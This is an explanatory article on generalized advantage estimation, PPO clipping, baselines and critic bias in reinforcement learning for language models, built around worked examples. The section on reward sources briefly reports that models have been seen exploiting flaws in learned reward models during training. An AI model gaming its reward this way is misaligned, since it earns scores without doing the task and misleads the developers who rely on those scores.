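# Generalized advantage estimation and credit assignment to intermediate steps in reinforcement learning from feedback

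## Training a language model on one reward per response

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. GAE uses a sequence of actions, the rewards that followed and a learned forecast of future reward to compute a number for each action. The number is positive if training should make the action more likely and negative if training should make it less likely. Language-model developers adopted GAE along with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

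A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It may write thousands of them and receive one reward for the whole response, but the training update has to raise or lower the probability of each token. The credit assignment problem is to work out which tokens contributed to the reward and which made no difference, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is one way to address it.

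### Text generation as a series of decisions

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, map text generation onto the states, actions, transitions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy is the language model with parameters $\theta$, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible next token. The next state is the current state with the chosen token appended. The episode ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

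The current prefix and the token the model writes fully determine the next prefix, so the transition is deterministic. The only uncertainty is in which tokens the model will choose later. When a robot pushes a door, by contrast, how the door will move is also uncertain.

The reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives a terminal reward equal to the score $R(x,y)$ of the complete response $y$. Developers usually don't discount rewards for delay, so a reward received after 10,000 tokens counts in full.

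One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most work on human feedback treats the problem this way, as a "bandit" problem with one decision and one reward. *From r to Q\** (2024) calls it a contradiction that developers learn the reward for whole responses but then optimize token by token. The choice between the two views doesn't change the total being maximized, but it matters when assigning credit to individual tokens.

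### Where the reward comes from

For most requests, no rule can settle whether a response is good, so developers train a reward model to imitate human (or AI) preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The team then trained a network to score each response so that the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. These scores are noisy even before an algorithm divides the reward among the steps of a response: labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy.

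In mathematics and code, the reward can come from a verifier, a program or rule that checks the outcome. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives the typical case as a reward of 1 if the answer extracted from the response matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek used rules like this to train its R1-Zero reasoning model, with an equally weighted reward for following the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in such reward models during large-scale training. A verifier's check of the final answer is much harder to exploit, but it does not assess anything before that answer.

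There is often one more ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues list the troubles it should prevent: degraded language, over-optimization of an imperfect reward, and forgetting of earlier skills. The penalty compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token. With the reward model's score on the last token, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) builds the per-token reward like this:

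$$r_t = -\beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right] + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The InstructGPT team used $\beta = 0.02$. If the model being trained gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty for that token is $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014.

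*Back to Basics* (2024) points out that this penalty is the only nonzero reward for every token except the last. The penalty is computed for each token, but it doesn't measure whether the token helps with the task, so a wrong token can receive a smaller penalty than one the solution needed.

Even this intermediate reward is becoming less common. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative to PPO, puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss instead of the reward, as does *VinePPO* (2024), so every intermediate reward is zero. Shah and colleagues show that GRPO's version gives a biased gradient for the intended penalty, while putting the plain log-ratio in the reward gives an unbiased one. In their experiments, the unbiased version produced better models. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models now omit the penalty entirely.

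### The policy gradient and REINFORCE

No one can differentiate a verifier's verdict with respect to a model's parameters. The parameters do control how probable each response is, though, and that turns out to be enough. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to the expected reward $J(\theta)$, this identity gives an average over sampled responses of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token:

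$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the token $a_t$ more likely after the prefix $s_t$. The weight $\Psi_t$ determines whether to move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. Most credit assignment methods for language models are ways of choosing $\Psi_t$.

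The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the whole return, the total reward of the episode, as in REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Every token in a response with reward 1 gets a weight of 1, and every token in a response with reward 0 gets a weight of 0. Developers normally subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, so that a failed response can get a negative weight, which makes its tokens less likely. All tokens in a response still get the same weight.

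In *Training LLMs using RL*, Feng compares training on one reward per response to training a fifth-grader to become a mathematician by grading only the final answers. Nobody grades the scratch work, and each correct answer slightly reinforces every habit that went into it.

In most reinforcement learning, an easy first improvement is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it. This changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end of the response and isn't discounted, because the same reward follows every token.

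### PPO's clipped objective

Policy-gradient methods in their basic form use each batch of samples for one update and then discard it. That is wasteful for language models, which must generate text one token at a time but can score a finished text in a single pass. PPO reuses the batch for several updates. The trouble with reuse is that after the first update, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the responses, and repeated steps on stale data can wreck it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deal with this by maximizing

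$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much more likely the token has become since the old model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated it. The term $A_t$ estimates the token's advantage, which is roughly how much better the token was than the model's average choice at that point. The constant $\varepsilon$ is usually about 0.2.

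Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, PPO raises the probability, but above 0.12 the objective is flat and the token contributes no further gradient. If its advantage is negative, PPO lowers the probability, and the gradient disappears below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes clipping one-sided, so if a token with a positive advantage falls to 0.07 as a side effect of changes elsewhere, the gradient still pushes its probability back up.

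Schulman and colleagues compared training with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. These tasks used tiny networks and differed greatly from training a chatbot, but the InstructGPT team kept the same value of $\varepsilon$.

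PPO takes the ratio token by token. The exact correction for a whole response would multiply all the token ratios together, but Han and Hu explain that over a long response this product can span several orders of magnitude, so a few samples dominate the rest. Separate ratios stay close to 1, but they correct only for the changed choice at each prefix, not for the updated model reaching different prefixes. This is tolerable while the updated model stays close to the old one, which clipping is meant to encourage.

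PPO's clipping limits how far a token's probability moves on one batch, while the advantage estimate $A_t$ determines the direction. Clipping does not correct errors in $A_t$, so a token that is wrongly given credit is still reinforced.

### One decisive line in ten

Suppose a model writes a ten-line solution to find the last digit of $7^{100}$. In line 4, it makes the key observation that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 100 is a multiple of four, the answer is 1. In line 7, it states that 7 is prime, which is true but irrelevant. The verifier sees the correct final answer and returns a reward of 1, so REINFORCE makes lines 4 and 7 more likely with the same weight. In another attempt, the model finds the cycle again but makes a mistake in line 9 and answers 3. The line that identifies the cycle then gets the same low reward as the mistake.

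These errors cancel out over many attempts. Suppose the model finds the cycle in half its attempts, and succeeds 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is then 60%. With that average as the baseline, each token gets a weight of +0.4 in a correct response and −0.6 in a wrong one. The cycle line's weight averages +0.3. If the remark about primes turns up at random, its weight correctly averages zero.

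It can take many responses for this noise to average out. Among eight responses that contain the remark, the average weight on it will typically differ from zero by about 0.17, which is more than half the true signal for the decisive line. Training will then make the model more or less likely to mention prime numbers, even though the remark doesn't affect the reward, and later batches will have to undo the change. A longer response contains more irrelevant remarks like this, each adding noise, but still receives only one reward.

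### How long the responses are

Responses have become much longer since developers adopted this setup. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) puts a typical response in early training from human feedback at around 500 tokens. The InstructGPT team capped responses at 1,000 tokens.

Hard competition mathematics now takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, by the same survey's estimate. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model averaged 23,000 tokens per question on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, up from 12,000 for the previous version. Training causes some of this growth. R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training with a reward that checked only answers and format. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information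 to guide the update of every token choice in a 23,000-token response.

Runs are longer still for agents, which alternate over many turns between writing and receiving results from tools or other software. Zhang gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens and above. The runs recorded in *Interlock* (2026) averaged about 84,000 tokens over 28 turns, and one in twenty exceeded 171,000 tokens. *FrontierSmith* (2026) tested three coding agents on open-ended problems, and all three averaged more than 100 turns and three million tokens, though these were evaluations, not training runs.

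Such totals overstate the number of decisions, because an agent's record can include text that the model read but did not write. The Interlock training sets contain roughly 17,000 supervised tokens per run, which is probably a better guide to how many tokens would have to be weighted in an update, but is still many for one reward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which only the final token of the agent's last turn receives a reward. Zhang notes that if training then applies one weight to the whole run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

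## Advantages, baselines and bootstrapping

To give each token its own weight, one first has to define what it means for a single token to help. Reinforcement learning does so with three functions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the paper that gave GAE its name, define them for undiscounted rewards:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l\ge 0} r_{t+l}\,\Big|\,s_t=s\right],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{l\ge 0} r_{t+l}\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

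The value $V$ is the expected total reward if the policy $\pi$ continues from the prefix $s$. The action value $Q$ is the expected total reward if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ continues from there. The advantage $A$ is $Q - V$, so it is positive for a token that is better than the policy's average choice at that point. All three depend on the policy, so they shift with every update. The same half-finished proof usually has a higher value for a stronger model.

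$V$ is the average of $Q$ over the policy's possible next tokens, so the advantages at any prefix average to zero under the policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact and also shows that if the reward lies between 0 and 1, so do $V$ and $Q$, and no advantage can exceed 1 in absolute value.

When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, $V(s)$ is the probability that a continuation from $s$ succeeds, as *TPPO* (2026) points out. For text there is a further simplification. Appending token $a$ to prefix $s$ always gives the same next prefix $s'$, so $Q(s,a)=V(s')$ for every token except the last, where $Q$ is the reward itself. A token's true advantage is therefore the change it makes in the probability of success:

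$$A(s,a)=V(s')-V(s)$$

*VinePPO* applies this to solutions of competition mathematics problems, estimating the probability of a correct answer before and after each step. Most steps changed that probability little or not at all.

The identity fails when something other than the model affects the next prefix. If an agent runs a web search, the results become part of the prefix, so the change in success probability depends on both the decision to search and the results that happened to come back. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) separate these effects by showing that the return equals the value of the starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus a similar term for each random response of the environment (luck). The luck terms are zero when the model only generates text.

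### A four-step example

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in four steps. It restates the problem in step 1, chooses an approach in step 2, tidies the resulting equation in step 3, and in step 4 does the final calculation, which it gets wrong one time in five. At step 2, the model finds a neat substitution one time in five, which raises its chance of success to 0.8. Otherwise it takes a clumsy approach with a 0.3 chance of success. The value before step 2 is the weighted average of these chances, $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

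In one sampled solution, the model finds the substitution and gets the right answer, for a reward of 1. Treating each step as a single action gives these numbers:

| Step | Success probability before | Success probability after | True advantage | Return minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

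The true advantages assign credit correctly, but computing them requires the exact success probability after each step. Return minus value, in the last column, requires only the final reward and the value before the step. It looks badly wrong because restating the problem gets as much credit as finding the substitution.

The reason is that return minus value includes everything that happened later. Pan and Schölkopf show that when transitions are deterministic, the return minus the starting value equals the sum of all the advantages that follow. The same holds from any later prefix, so the 0.6 at step 1 is the sum of its own advantage and those of the next three steps, $0+0.4+0+0.2$.

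Over many samples the later advantages cancel, because they average zero at every prefix. After step 1, 40% of continuations succeed. Step 1 gets +0.6 when the continuation succeeds and −0.4 when it fails, for an average of $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0$. After the substitution, 80% succeed, so step 2 averages $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, and both averages match the true advantages.

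The average converges slowly, though. Even averaged over 100 continuations, step 1's weight will typically be off by about 0.05. Training also rarely samples exactly the same text twice, so much of the averaging has to happen across similar steps in different responses, through shared parameters.

### Six weights with the same average

Schulman and colleagues list six choices of the weight $\Psi_t$ that all give the same expected policy gradient. The table applies them to step 2 of the sampled solution. Its variances are for the case where $V$ and $Q$ are exact, the baseline $b$ is $V$, and a single parameter sets the log odds of finding the substitution.

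| Weight | Formula | Value at step 2 | Variance of the gradient at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward of the episode | $\sum_{t'\ge 0} r_{t'}$ | 1 | 0.106 |
| Reward from this action on | $\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}$ | 1 | 0.106 |
| The same, minus a baseline | $\sum_{t'\ge t} r_{t'} - b(s_t)$ | 0.6 | 0.042 |
| Action value | $Q(s_t,a_t)$ | 0.8 | 0.078 |
| Advantage | $A(s_t,a_t)$ | 0.4 | 0.014 |
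| TD error | $r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ | 0.4 | 0.014 |

With one reward at the end, the first two weights are identical. For text, so are the last two.

The advantage does best here because it reduces two sources of variance. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) splits the variance of the policy gradient into three parts: which states the batch visits, which action the policy picks in each, and what happens afterwards. Replacing the return with $Q$ eliminates the third part. Subtracting $V$ usually shrinks the second, because the weight then measures how much better or worse the action was than the policy's average in that state, not how easy the problem was.

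Schulman and colleagues write that the advantage has "almost the lowest possible variance". The baseline that minimizes variance is slightly different from $V$. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, derive it, along with the exact cost of using any other baseline $b$:

$$b^*(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(a)\rVert^2\, Q(s,a)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(a)\rVert^2\right]},\qquad \text{extra variance}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(a)\rVert^2\right]\left(b(s)-b^*(s)\right)^2$$

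Here $g(a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The optimal baseline is an average of $Q$, like $V$, but it gives more weight to tokens with large gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the same kind of weighting for a baseline shared by a whole response. Computing the gradient norms takes a lot of computation, so most developers use the value function instead, as *KL for a KL* (2026) notes. Jiang and colleagues consider this close to optimal when gradient size and $Q$ are only loosely related.

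Subtracting the value usually gives almost the lowest variance, but not always, because the size of the gradient and the return can be closely related. A rare token has a large gradient, and in a well-trained model the rare tokens are often the bad ones. If the model in the example learned to find the substitution nine times out of ten, the value before step 2 would be 0.75, but the optimal baseline would be only 0.35. Subtracting the value would then give slightly more variance than subtracting nothing.

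### Why a baseline adds no bias

Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ changes the expected gradient at prefix $s$ by the average of $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. That average is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first equality uses the identity behind the policy gradient. The probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In other words, pushing every possible token up by the same amount doesn't change their probabilities.

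The proof works only if $b$ is the same for every token, because otherwise $b$ can't be moved outside the sum. If the baseline depends on the action, the sum becomes $\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is generally not zero. For example, if $b(s,a)=Q(s,a)$, the average weight is zero for every token, and the model learns nothing, however many samples it trains on.

Computing the missing term and adding it back corrects this. Several research groups did so and reported large reductions in variance. Tucker and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and found that learned baselines of this kind did no better than ordinary ones. They also examined the code behind three of the earlier papers and found that it departed from the unbiased methods the papers described. The resulting bias was crucial to the reported gains.

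Han and Hu show that a baseline can be random, provided it is independent of the response given the prompt. It can therefore use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, or a reference solution hidden from the policy. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *Le Critique* that a baseline can't use later tokens of the same response, that response's reward, or any feedback the response receives afterwards, because the current token may have influenced all of these.

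Han and Hu caution that the proof averages over the current model's probabilities, whereas algorithms like PPO reuse samples from an older version of the model. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for this difference at each prefix, but clipping or truncating it makes the correction inexact. Suppose two tokens each had probability 0.5 under the older model and now have 0.7 and 0.3. The baseline's contributions cancel with the true ratios, 1.4 and 0.6, but not with ratios clipped to 1.2 and 0.8. With the clipped ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the average update.

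### Estimates that give the right gradient

Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimate γ-just if using it in place of the true advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, a γ-just estimate is simply one that gives the right policy gradient on average. (With γ below 1, the target is itself a biased version of the gradient of total reward.)

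This is a weaker requirement than estimating the advantage correctly. In the example, the raw return after the substitution averages 0.8, while the true advantage is 0.4, but the return is still γ-just. The extra 0.4 is the value before step 2. The return also includes this value when the model takes the clumsy approach, so it cancels like any other baseline.

Schulman and colleagues prove that an estimate is γ-just if it has the form $\hat{Q}_t-b_t$, where $\hat{Q}_t$ equals $Q(s_t,a_t)$ on average and $b_t$ depends only on the prefix before $a_t$. The observed return can serve as $\hat{Q}_t$ because $Q$ is defined as the expected return. Any prediction made from the prefix alone can be used for $b_t$, even if it is inaccurate.

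### Two jobs for a critic

In practice $V$ is unknown, so developers train a critic to predict it. Venkatraman and colleagues distinguish two uses for the critic's prediction $\hat{V}$. As a baseline, it is subtracted from the observed return, giving the weight $R-\hat{V}(s_t)$. As a bootstrap, it replaces the part of the return that hasn't arrived yet, giving $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})-\hat{V}(s_t)$ for any token before the last. The same prediction error has very different effects in the two uses.

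Suppose the critic in the example correctly predicts 0.4 before step 2 but misjudges both approaches. It predicts 0.5 after the substitution, where the true value is 0.8, and 0.6 after the clumsy approach, where the true value is 0.3.

| Second step | True advantage | Average of return minus prediction | Bootstrapped weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat substitution | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Clumsy approach | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

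Return minus prediction still gives more weight to the substitution than to the clumsy approach, because the actual rewards determine the difference between them. The bootstrapped weights are higher for the clumsy approach, so every new batch again trains the model toward it.

The critic's error after the substitution also affects the weight on step 3, but there it adds only noise. The prediction of 0.5 is 0.3 too low for every possible third step, so it acts as a poor baseline. The baseline proof covers an error in $\hat{V}(s_t)$ because that error is the same for all the tokens that could come next. The proof fails for an error in $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$, which can differ from one token to another because the next prefix contains the token being judged.

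The noise from a poor baseline can still be costly. On a simulated humanoid, Tucker and colleagues found much higher variance with learned baselines than with nearly exact ones. But more data reduces noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of a gradient estimated from $B$ responses as

$$\text{error}=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{B}$$

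A larger batch reduces variance but not bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that even with unlimited samples, bias can prevent an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that isn't even a local optimum.

Bootstrapping is still attractive because it removes the noise from later events, so the weight on step 2 no longer depends on whether the model makes a mistake in step 4. In the example, the bootstrapped gradient has a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.042 for return minus value. With four samples or fewer, the bootstrapped gradient has the smaller expected squared error, even though its average points in the wrong direction. From five samples on, return minus value is more accurate, and the gap widens as the batch grows. With a more accurate critic, bootstrapping would remain the better choice up to a larger batch size. GAE allows intermediate choices between the two through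 its parameter λ, which sets how much the estimate relies on the critic's predictions instead of observed rewards.

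## How generalized advantage estimation works

GAE builds the weight on each action from temporal-difference (TD) errors. The TD error of an action is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The TD error is the reward for the action, plus the critic's discounted prediction after it, minus the critic's prediction before it. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a language model, gives the TD error for the case where γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end of the response. For every token before the last, it is the change in the critic's prediction. For the last token, it is the reward minus the critic's final prediction, because the value after the end of the response is zero.

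Learning from changes in a prediction is a much older idea than GAE. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who on Monday predicts a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. A conventional method waits until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast, while a temporal-difference (TD) method corrects it on Tuesday by raising the forecast for days like Monday. Sutton used the change to train the forecaster. GAE also uses it to judge actions, so a token that raises the predicted chance of success from 50% to 75% has a TD error of +0.25.

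### Averaging short and long estimates

A single TD error is the bootstrapped weight from the four-step example, and it depends heavily on the critic's next prediction. Adding the next TD error moves that dependence one action later:

$$\delta_t+\gamma\delta_{t+1}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\hat V(s_{t+2})-\hat V(s_t)$$

The prediction $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ has disappeared, because the first TD error adds $\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$ and the second subtracts it. The same cancellation works for any number of TD errors. Adding $k$ of them gives the k-step estimate, where a "step" means one action:

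$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l}+\gamma^k\hat V(s_{t+k})-\hat V(s_t)$$

When $k$ reaches the end of the response, no prediction of future reward is left, and the estimate is the observed return minus $\hat V(s_t)$.

Schulman and colleagues note in the GAE paper that the bias generally shrinks as $k$ grows, because $\gamma^k$ multiplies the remaining prediction. This discounting disappears when $\gamma$ is 1, as it usually is for language models, so a prediction made 10,000 tokens later counts in full. A longer estimate is then less biased only if the critic's later predictions are better or the estimate reaches the end of the response.

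Instead of choosing one $k$, GAE averages all the estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ each time $k$ grows by one. For an episode that never ends, this is

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)}$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights sum to 1. To simplify the average, count how often each TD error occurs in it. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimate that covers more than $l$ actions, and the weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\dots)=\lambda^l$. It also carries a factor of $\gamma^l$ wherever it occurs, so

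$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The sum of TD errors reduces to its first term at λ = 0 and telescopes to the observed return minus the critic's prediction at λ = 1.

### What changes when the response ends

If $D$ actions remain, counting the current one, there are only $D$ different estimates to average. Wei and colleagues give the weights as

$$w_k=(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}\ \text{ for } k<D,\qquad w_D=\lambda^{D-1}$$

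The longest estimate gets all the weight that would have gone to estimates past the end. The weights still sum to 1, and the closed form is the same except that its sum stops at the last action.

When the only reward comes at the end, only the longest estimate includes it. Each of the others is the difference between two of the critic's predictions. The actual outcome therefore has a weight of $\lambda^{D-1}$ in the average, which can be tiny for a token far from the end of a long response.

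*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats this concentration of weight as a flaw, which it calls "tail-mass collapse." It proposes spreading the leftover weight over all $D$ estimates in proportion to their original weights. With λ = 0.95 and four actions left, this cuts the weight of the longest estimate from 0.86 to 0.23.

They tested the change on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with 20 random seeds and otherwise identical default PPO settings. The lander learned substantially faster and landed sooner when they applied the change at each episode's actual end, but applying it at a fixed limit of 1,000 actions made little difference. Lunar Lander gives rewards throughout the flight, so its shorter estimates also contain real rewards. For a language model with one terminal reward, only the longest estimate includes that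 reward, and the change would take away much of that estimate's weight. Raising λ would not fully restore it, because as λ approaches 1 the modified weights approach $1/D$ each instead of putting all the weight on the observed return.

### Computing it backward

Computing each token's sum separately would take about 264 million terms for a 23,000-token response. But every term after the first in $\hat A_t$ also occurs in $\hat A_{t+1}$, multiplied by one less factor of $\gamma\lambda$. This gives the recursion

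$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

A program can therefore start at the last token and make a single pass backward:

```
next_value = 0
next_advantage = 0
for t = T, T-1, ..., 1:
    delta = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
    advantage[t] = delta + gamma * lam * next_advantage
    target[t] = advantage[t] + value[t]
    next_value = value[t]
    next_advantage = advantage[t]
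```

The two zeros at the top are correct only if the episode has really ended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a flag to the recursion that resets both quantities to zero wherever an episode ends. Without this flag, a program that stores several responses end to end would pass credit from the start of one response back to the end of the previous one.

### Training the critic on the same batch

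The `target` line in the code computes the number that the critic should learn to predict at each prefix. It adds the old critic's prediction back to the GAE advantage. According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), many implementations compute the target this way and then train the critic to minimize the squared difference between its new prediction and the target. With λ = 1, the target is the observed return. With λ = 0 and no intermediate reward, it is the old critic's prediction one token later. Values of λ in between mix the two.

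The critic can use a different λ from the policy. Wei and colleagues write that developers who use separate values typically set the critic's λ to 1, so that it learns from actual outcomes. Schulman and colleagues also trained their critic on observed returns. They tried targets with λ below 1 and noticed no difference in performance.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises keeping the target fixed while fitting the critic. If the gradient also flowed through the target, training could reduce the loss by moving the target toward the prediction, without making the prediction more accurate.

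Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages with the old critic, update the policy, and only then update the critic. Fitting the critic first would add bias. In an extreme case, the critic memorizes the batch and predicts 1 at every prefix of a response that earned a reward of 1. Every TD error is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from that response. Such a critic breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action it helps to judge, because it has already been fitted to the response's outcome.

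### The four-step solution with a good critic and a flat one

In the algebra example, the substitution in step 2 raised the success probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and the final answer was correct. A critic that predicted the true probabilities would give TD errors of 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.2.

At λ = 0.5, the backward pass starts with 0.2 at step 4. Step 3 gets $0+0.5\times0.2=0.1$, step 2 gets $0.4+0.5\times0.1=0.45$, and step 1 gets $0+0.5\times0.45=0.225$. The table compares this critic with a flat one that predicts 0.5 at every prefix.

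| Step | Exact critic, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Flat critic, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | 0 | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 2. Find the substitution | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3. Tidy the equation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4. Calculate the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With an exact critic, λ affects the variance of the weights but not their average. The weights in the table match the true advantages at λ = 0 and seem to get worse as λ rises, but the table shows only one solution. In one out of five solutions that use the substitution, the model gets the last step wrong, and the weight on step 2 is then 0.4 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 0.5 and −0.4 at λ = 1. Averaged over successes and failures, the weight on step 2 is 0.4 at all three settings, with standard deviations of 0, 0.1 and 0.4.

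Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds in general in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. With an exact critic, each TD error equals the true advantage on average. Later advantages average zero at every prefix, so adding later TD errors with any weights adds noise without changing the average.

With the flat critic, by contrast, λ = 1 works better than λ = 0. At λ = 0 the last step gets all the credit and the substitution gets zero in every sample. More data wouldn't help, because the critic's predictions don't distinguish the two approaches. At λ = 1 every step of a successful solution gets 0.5, so one sample doesn't separate the steps, but over many samples the substitution averages $0.8-0.5=+0.3$ and the clumsy approach $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. These averages differ by 0.5, as the true advantages do, so training correctly favors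 the substitution.

At λ = 0.5, the flat critic gives averages of +0.075 and −0.05. The order is right, but the gap is only a quarter of its proper size because the reward is multiplied by λ twice before it reaches step 2. The reward keeps its full weight at step 4, so a flat critic with λ below 1 shifts credit toward the end of the response, regardless of where the important decision was made.

Su and colleagues also derive the exact bias for a critic with errors. Write $e(s)$ for the critic's prediction minus the true value. With γ = 1, the average GAE weight for an action differs from the action's true advantage by

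$$-e(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(s_{t+k})\mid s_t,a_t\right]$$

The first term is the same for every possible next token, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the expected gradient. Only the critic's errors after the action can bias the gradient. Their weights add up to $1-\lambda^{D-1}$, which is the share of GAE's average that doesn't come from the actual outcome. At λ = 1 that share is zero, so the critic's errors add no bias. This result assumes that the samples come from the current policy, so it doesn't cover the errors that PPO introduces by clipping and by reusing old responses.

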